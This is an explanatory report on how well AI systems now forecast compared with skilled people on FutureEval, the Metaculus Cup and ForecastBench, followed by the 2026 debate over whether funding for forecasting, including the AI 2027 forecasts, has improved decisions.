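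Kokotajlo's 2021 story has an impressive record for a forecast of up to five years, but it is only one forecast, and people probably remember it because it turned out well. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure his calibration. In the original post, he challenged anyone who later faulted his judgement to show an equally detailed story of their own from 2021. That is a reasonable demand, since Muehlhauser found that older forecasts lacked this kind of comparison.

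Collier asked how much the success should raise anyone's confidence in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo answered that it should raise it, but only to a limited extent. The 2021 story covered more years, and he had foreseen the moves from text prediction to chatbots, then to step-by-step reasoning, and then to agents. *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more upheaval, including AI taking over AI research, which he expects to be harder to predict.

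## Can AI systems now forecast as well as the best people?

The best AI forecasters now do about as well as teams of skilled people on questions that settle within a few months, though they were clearly behind in mid-2025. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute run the two main tests. Forecasters in both tests answer before the event, so an AI model can't have read the outcome during its training.

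### FutureEval

A forecasting bot is a program that gives a language model a question, usually along with recent news, and submits the model's answer as a forecast. Metaculus runs regular contests for bots, now under the name FutureEval. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus released a question every two hours and closed it an hour and a half later. The 327 questions covered elections, sport, business and other topics, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

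Metaculus also gave 100 of these questions, picked largely at random, to ten professional forecasters with strong track records on its site. They had three days for each question and could discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that time and couldn't see what the professionals had said.

Metaculus ranked the bots on the 227 questions outside the shared set and made a team of the top ten. Picking the ten that did best on the shared questions would have overstated the bots' skill, because some of them would have been lucky on those questions. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The score is a peer score between the two teams, 100 × ln(b / h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better. The last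 column of the table expresses the average gap as the probability that the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals gave 70%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
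| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 69.8% |

The bots showed no sign of catching up with the professional forecasters in the first four seasons. Ben Wilson of Metaculus reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) that the gap had almost closed by spring 2026. The professionals were still more accurate on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins.

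The summer result in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) is a statistical tie, which doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. The p-value was 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The bots' true equivalent of 70% could therefore be from about 66% to 74%.

Individual professionals still hold most of the top places. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. Metaculus points out that luck affects rankings of individuals more than comparisons of teams.

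The bots did best on numerical questions, where they led by 3.5 points in spring, though on fewer than 30 questions. When the answer had to be a whole number, some bot makers put all the probability on whole numbers, which people drawing a probability curve can't easily do. This raised scores without improving the forecasts, so Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it noticed.

### The Metaculus Cup

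People and AI systems compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In the spring 2026 Cup, people came first and second and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup. No AI had won before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

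Results on fifty questions depend a lot on luck. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen and has an interest in playing them up. A high rank can also be misleading. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd in the spring Cup against 1,130 people, in the top 3%, but most of the people it beat had answered only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the bot also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

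### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program writes from templates using public data on things like share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions", taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a forecasting site run by RAND.

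The superforecasters have taken part only once, in July 2024, so they answered different questions from the AI systems of 2026. To compare them on market questions, the Institute measures each forecaster against the market:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score on the same questions

A negative adjusted score means that the forecaster beat the market. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have settled, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.017. The best AI system, from Cassi AI, had an adjusted score of −0.022. These figures come from Dominus (2026), *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the Institute's public data.

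In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time an AI had done so. On the overall score, tests of whether the AI systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it. The Institute said that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

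AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Those questions suit AI systems because answering them mostly means looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened. Market questions are more often about unusual events, so the Institute considers them the better test of judgement.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*. It objected that the Institute was comparing AI systems that were still improving with a human result from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research from Tetlock's tournaments had shown that teams beat individuals.

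These are good objections to ForecastBench, but FutureEval largely avoids them. Its professionals answer the same questions as the bots each season and can talk to one another, and in the spring season they beat the bots only narrowly. Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead over the bots as support, but that lead came from the 2025 seasons. Metaculus published the spring result in September, after Good Judgment's reply.

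The Institute's method also assumes that markets were as hard to beat in 2024 as they are now. If markets have become more accurate since, it is harder for an AI system to beat them by the same margin now. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had faced an easier mix of questions, and found that correcting for the mix hardly changed their score.

Published ForecastBench figures from different dates are hard to compare. ForecastBench converts the adjusted score into an index on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The conversion depends on the market's average error across all questions, which rose by more than a third in four months. The superforecasters' index for market questions therefore fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, though their two-year-old forecasts hadn't changed.

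### Copying the market

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so an AI system can do fairly well by repeating that price. Good Judgment pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted only the price would score 70.9 on the index. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August, 204 scored no better than that. The Institute also runs its own basic models with and without the price. On average, they scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, still less than they would have scored by copying the price.

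Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so both improved on the market price. The superforecasters had seen the price too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The two results show that the best AI system improves on a market by about as much as superforecasters do. They are weaker evidence of how well either would forecast a question with no market.

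Even that advantage is uncertain. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market and, after accounting for the number of comparisons, found that none beat it clearly enough to rule out luck. Dominus argues that Cassi's system and the superforecasters deserve a separate test because others had singled them out beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark, but less so for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out because it was already leading.

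### Back-tests

Waiting for questions to settle is slow, so researchers also use back-tests, which ask an AI system about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. The answer can leak in if the model's training data includes the event, or if a search returns a page updated afterwards. A few leaks can make a large difference. If a system would score 0.15 on 100 questions without leaks but knows the answers to 20 of them, its score improves to about 0.12.

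The Financial Times back-tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024, and took steps to keep later information out. By Good Judgment's account, the system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market-based figures. Good Judgment says its superforecasters did better, for example by giving a rate cut in September 2025 a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. The advantage on that one question was small, since a 92% forecast that comes true gets a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with 0 for a 100% forecast.

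### What the bots do

Metaculus's own bots use a simple method. A program searches the news and passes a summary to a language model, with instructions to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way the question could settle as no and one way it could settle as yes. The program asks five times and combines the answers. The instructions also include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. This makes sense because 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring settled as no, and Dillon's study of PredictionBook found that people tend to overestimate the chance of yes.

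In the second quarter of 2025, a bot like this came second out of 96. By spring 2026, the best bot of this kind came 18th out of 173, because other bots were doing much more research. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, discards old or irrelevant results, and gives the rest to several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and makes the final forecast. GreeneiBot2, the winner in spring, runs several research services at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question.

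It is harder to say which of these steps matters. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, covering autumn 2025, concluded that among bots using leading models, the software around the model made a much larger difference than the choice of model. In the spring 2026 survey, using GPT-5.4, a newer model, had the strongest link with a bot's score, but none of the 33 links Metaculus tested was statistically significant after it corrected for the number of tests. There is better evidence that longer reasoning helps. Metaculus ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and all eight did better at the higher level.

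Averaging bots' forecasts helps only up to a point. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did better than the top bot alone, but larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals. Among people, however, Metaculus had found that the median of all forecasters usually beat a small group with the best records. The larger bot teams include many weak bots, and bots built on the same few models probably make the same mistakes. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in spring, included xAI's model Grok partly because its errors tend to differ from the other models' errors.

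Skilled people also start from base rates, look for news and compare notes, but they have less time. De Neufville estimates a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's AI read Amharic election results from Ethiopia's electoral board. De Neufville used to think human judgement gave people a lasting advantage, but he now thinks people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long. He also lists the bots' weaknesses, such as being unable to read some web pages, being overconfident and missing connections that a person would notice.

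Many top human forecasters now use AI for research as well, so some of the human scores may already include help from machines.

### How much accuracy is left to gain?

The computer scientist Daniel Reeves suspects that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. If he is right, AI systems will soon stop improving at forecasting. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football games and 6% on cinema takings.

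Scott Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), arguing that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched through rules such as salary caps. In the football study, markets beat a forecast of 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score. Metaculus's professionals, who mostly forecast world politics, have beaten the equivalent baseline by 0.13.

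Alexander used three comparisons to estimate where AI might level off on a scale where an average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, professionals about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then worked out what each level would mean when the market price is 50% and the event goes on to happen.

| If AI improves on the best people by as much as… | Score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
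| prediction markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| chess programs improved on the best players | 85 | 62% |

An average move from 50% to 54% can come from much larger moves in individual forecasts. Suppose a calibrated forecaster looks at many markets priced at 50%, and says 64% for half of them and 36% for the rest. The events that happen will have had an average forecast of 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54%. For an average of 62%, the two forecasts would have to be about 75% and 25%. Both of these forecasters would tell a reader much more than the market did.

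Alexander gives AI about a 70% chance of going far beyond the best people. He says the levels in the table are rough. He guessed some of the scores with help from AI, and progress in forecasting may not resemble progress in chess.

### Questions that take longer to settle

FutureEval's spring questions all settled between January and May 2026. The superforecasters' answers in ForecastBench date from July 2024, so they can't have been scored on questions that took much more than two years to settle. Matching people on questions about the next few months doesn't show that AI systems can forecast technology five years ahead.

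Few of the questions are about technology, and those that are tend to concern companies and governments. For example, one was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Answering that takes knowledge of business and law, but little understanding of what AI will be able to do.

AI forecasters have also underestimated AI, as people have. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

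AI systems have also been weaker at conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one thing is if another happens, such as whether a new law would slow the release of AI models. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, they did significantly worse on these forecasts than on ordinary questions. The researchers he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional forecasts and expected it to catch up gradually.

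## Has this forecasting led to better decisions?

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch argued that effective altruists should stop paying for forecasting because it had changed so little. Abramovitch had ranked first on Manifold for about a year. He pointed out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, so he was arguing against his own interest.

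By his estimate, effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million and thousands of person-years on forecasting. Other causes could show results for that kind of money, such as the roughly 200,000 lives he said the Against Malaria Foundation had saved by distributing bed nets. He knew of no forecast that had demonstrably improved an important decision. He compared forecasting to blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, because enthusiasts of both had started with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it.

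He thought the funding continued because forecasting had become part of the culture. It is a game that suits people who enjoy being right when others are wrong, and it feels like useful work because someone who corrects a market from 57% to 53% can believe they have improved the world's knowledge.

The value of correcting a forecast depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million. It is worth taking whenever the loss is more than 5% likely, so changing the forecast from 57% to 53% would not affect the decision, but changing it from 3% to 8% would. A superforecaster who works at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, knew of no important institution that would respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%.

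### Counting the money

The $100 million figure is rough. Abramovitch added up grants from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets, and later talked of doing a full tally that would include investments. He had listed the Swift Centre, a British forecasting group, among those that had received millions, but had to correct this after a member of the group replied that it earned most of its money from clients. Another forum user put Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants at about $50 million over nearly a decade. Both totals could be right, because Abramovitch also counted other funders and their investments in companies such as Manifold.

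The grants to the Forecasting Research Institute are easier to check. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* records $6.3 million over three years from December 2022, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records $10.1 million over three years from February 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel* adds $1.1 million for the panel of experts that became LEAP, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — Tripwire Capability Evaluations* adds about $360,000 for forecasting when AI systems will reach warning levels on tests of dangerous abilities. The four grants total about $17.8 million, so Abramovitch was roughly right about the scale.

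The main funder, Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, before Abramovitch published his post. It had supported forecasting since 2015 and made it a separate cause area in 2023, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. The fund gave $15.9 million in 2025, according to a commenter on the post. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. Abramovitch welcomed the closure and expected the grants to continue at $5 million or more.

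### The institute's reply

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and co-founded it with Tetlock, wrote the longest reply. He agreed that the impact of forecasting was far from what he had hoped, but said that much of that impact was confidential. He said the institute had informed AI companies' decisions about when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. It had also advised senior American national security officials and had contacts with several government agencies.

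His public evidence was mostly citations of the institute's work, including by the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, RAND, the *New York Times* and *The Economist*. Rosenberg thought it fair to compare the institute with think tanks and with Our World in Data, a public statistics website, because the benefits of such work are spread widely and hard to trace.

Abramovitch answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. He offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and look at the confidential cases. He accepted that diffuse benefits are hard to measure, but wanted Rosenberg to estimate how much money each decision involved and how much the institute had changed that decision.

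The estimate he wanted would compare the institute's funding with the value its forecasts add. Its 2025 grant comes to about $3.4 million a year. If its forecasts informed $1 billion of spending a year, they would have to make that spending about a third of one percent more valuable to cover the grant. That seems easy to achieve, but nobody has measured how much spending the forecasts inform or how much they improve it. Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on a site that collects forecasts of social science results, suggested pooling the confidential cases and making rough estimates of this kind. Abramovitch distrusted any calculation that multiplies a small percentage by a very large sum.

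Other critics asked whether the institute's influence had been good. One argued that the companies' safety policies were poor and that the institute might have made them worse, because the superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given AI a very small chance of causing human extinction. Rosenberg replied that the work with companies mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. He had shared the confidential cases with the institute's funders so that they could judge them, which is reasonable for the funders but gives outsiders no new evidence.

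Another reader observed that Rosenberg's case depended almost entirely on AI. Rosenberg accepted that funders should compare most of the institute's work with other AI projects. This is a harder test than Abramovitch's comparison with bed nets in one respect, because the institute has to compete with direct AI safety research.

### Decisions that forecasts may have changed

The clearest public case is an Open Philanthropy grant programme that invited proposals for better AI benchmarks. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had expected AI to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's impact did not depend on those scores. The programme's announcement cites the tournament, and Rosenberg says the funder told the institute that the forecasts had played a part. The forecast was right about the benchmarks and supported a specific action. However, Open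 Philanthropy was also the institute's main funder, so the example doesn't show that forecasts can persuade people who hadn't already paid for them.

Some evidence from outside the community comes from public health. Eli Lifland collected examples in 2021, including Metaculus forecasts of COVID-19 cases that the city government of El Paso, Texas, reportedly found useful, and a tournament that supported the Virginia Department of Health. Forecasts from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open were also sent to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lifland could not tell whether the agency had acted on them.

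Two cases involve charities. One commenter thought that Open Philanthropy's research into how hard it would be to produce cultured meat had probably improved how millions of dollars were spent, because funders could back campaigns against hen cages instead. Another doubted that it had moved people in the right direction. Founders Pledge funded a new forecasting team at a think tank on international security. Founders Pledge's superforecaster investigated the grant and found that almost everyone consulted valued the process more than the numbers. Writing a question that can be settled makes colleagues state where they disagree, even if nobody uses the resulting probability.

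Economists use forecasts more routinely, to decide how many participants an experiment needs. That number depends on how large an effect they expect. If the true effect is half as large as they assumed, they need about four times as many people. Vivalt now always uses forecasts for this calculation, and is planning a randomised trial of whether forecasts change decisions. Such a trial could answer Abramovitch's question better than a collection of examples.

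### Careers and policy

AI timelines have probably influenced more people than any of these projects. Rosenberg points out that 80,000 Hours uses them in its careers advice and that Anthropic's policy work draws on Dario Amodei's forecast of very powerful AI by 2027. A commenter on an earlier debate guessed that timelines research had shifted more charitable money in recent years than any other research. *AI 2027* also reached people in government. A forecaster at the Swift Centre believed that the US vice-president had read it, although that would not show that it changed any policy.

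Abramovitch was not convinced that forecasting research had contributed much to AI timelines. His doubt is reasonable for tournaments and prediction markets, his main targets, because most of the influential forecasts came from models, scenarios and company leaders. But it would be odd to exclude timelines from an assessment of forecasting just because they had more effect.

It is harder to show that those decisions were better. Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, so anyone who relied on a median date in the 2050s may have prepared too slowly, though possibly still earlier than they would have without a forecast. People who changed careers after reading a forecast had usually also read the arguments behind it, and nobody has separated the effect of the forecast from the effect of the arguments.

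The best-documented career effects are on forecasters. One lawyer said that a strong Metaculus record had led to work with Epoch AI, including a report on how fast robot production could grow. Abramovitch replied that in this case a forecasting record had helped someone get a job in forecasting.

### What was holding it back

Lifland had asked a similar question five years earlier, after noticing how few success stories he could name. He reasoned that a crowd forecast can improve a decision only if the question is relevant to the decision, the forecast is accurate and trusted, and the decision-maker is willing to use it. He doubted that unwillingness was the main obstacle among effective altruists, and blamed the questions and the way platforms rewarded forecasters.

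Good questions were hard to write, since the ones that were easy to write mostly asked people to extend a trend. Important questions often took days of research to forecast, but the platforms rewarded quick guesses on many questions. Lifland spent several months forecasting every Metaculus question due to settle within a year and a half, just to climb the rankings. Forecasters also had a reason not to share their reasoning, because when Lifland explained his, others moved towards his forecast and his advantage shrank.

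Open Philanthropy funded a Metaculus tournament on AI progress in which each question drew only 25 to 35 forecasters, who at first left few comments. When the organisers required three comments each, most people wrote very short ones.

Lack of time is becoming less of an obstacle. LEAP pays experts to answer its questions, and AI systems now match skilled teams on questions about the next few months, at very little cost. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. AI systems also have no ranking to protect and can write out their reasoning every time. People on open platforms and prediction markets still gain by keeping what they know to themselves.

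Choosing which questions to forecast remains difficult. To get officials to use forecasts more, Sarma and colleagues recommend replacing standalone probabilities with answers to conditional questions, such as how AI progress would differ under two investment policies. They also recommend that senior officials require planners to use the answers. AI systems have been weaker at conditional forecasts, so inexpensive AI forecasts do not yet solve the problem.

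Even the community's best-known AI survey has a more modest aim than producing numbers that directly inform important decisions. In a LessWrong comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Lifland wrote that it is meant to show how fast AI is moving compared with expectations and to identify who forecasts it well. He had spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and called the choice to run it borderline.

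Outside the community, the largest obstacle seems to be a lack of willingness to act on forecasts, which Lifland took for granted. The founder of Cultivate Labs, a forecasting company, reported that none of its more than 150 clients over 20 years had cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate. They cancelled because too few employees took part or managers ignored the results. Acting on a forecast could mean admitting a mistake or giving up some control. The founder sells forecasts and so has an interest in blaming the customers, but this account supports Abramovitch's main observation, since it describes two decades of forecasts that rarely changed anything.

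The founder suggested that leaders agree in advance on how a forecast will affect a decision. For instance, a health department could commit to hiring extra nurses if forecasters put the chance of a severe winter above 30%. Managers could still break the rule, but their staff would notice.

### Is it mostly a hobby?

People do enjoy forecasting, as several of its defenders admitted. Lifland said he had been somewhat addicted to Metaculus and then Manifold, and the superforecaster at Founders Pledge agreed that forecasting has more status among effective altruists than the evidence for it justifies. But people enjoy plenty of useful work, and the closure of the Forecasting Fund suggests that forecasting's popularity did not protect its budget.

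Robin Hanson wrote in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011) that recording accuracy is not enough, because records change little unless people respect those who have good ones. Members of LessWrong and neighbouring communities give each other that respect. The managers who ignored Cultivate Labs' forecasts worked in places where a poor forecasting record had no consequences for them. On this view, the forecasting communities have built a valuable culture that most institutions lack, but have had little success in spreading it.

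Abramovitch's critics also accused him of overlooking harm. One thought someone should write about the damage prediction markets do through gambling instead of calling forecasting useless. Successful forecasts carry a different risk. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed up the development they describe. Some commenters worried for similar reasons about forecasters who work for AI companies. These harms are plausible, but nobody in the dispute identified a particular decision a forecast had made worse.

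### Forecasters who campaign

The *AI 2027* team wants AI development to slow down, and an early forecast makes their case more urgent. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a post that forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies were not on track to make such a system safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training it.

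People may predict early dates because they want a pause, or want a pause because they expect early dates. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The team moved its dates later during 2025, although that weakened its case, and admitted in November that its model had failed to predict the new result. Someone who cared only about persuasion would have had little reason to do either.

But advocacy can distort a forecast even when everyone is honest. The team wrote the November post quickly because the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. A forecast that important also deserves more checking before publication. To address this, the team invited corrections. It also separates its prediction from the policy it hopes for by forecasting what would happen without a deliberate slowdown.

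Sarma and colleagues point out that two people can accept the same forecast and choose differently because they have different values and options. Someone could believe the 2027 date and still oppose a pause, for example because they expected rival countries to ignore it. Sarma and colleagues also recommend that outsiders rebuild influential models and look for flaws, as titotal did with the *AI 2027* model. Outside checks matter more because these groups share people. The member of the Swift Centre who answered Abramovitch had been head of policy at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, and said that the centre's forecasters had also worked on *AI 2027*.

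Abramovitch expected the scenario to damage its own cause because he thought its predictions would prove wrong, even with twice as long to come true, and people who warn about AI would then look like the boy who cried wolf. His examples were a robot economy that fills large parts of the ocean by early 2030 and a leading company where, by June 2027, most human staff can no longer contribute usefully.

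Lifland shared the worry and saw only about a one-in-three chance that robots would occupy a fifth of the oceans by the end of 2032. He thought many readers would still give the authors some credit if most staff became unnecessary in 2030 instead of 2027. He said most people had so far judged the scenario by whether events were moving in its direction. The November evidence made Abramovitch's second example look less far-fetched than it had in the spring, but the first still depends on factories and robots that nobody has built.
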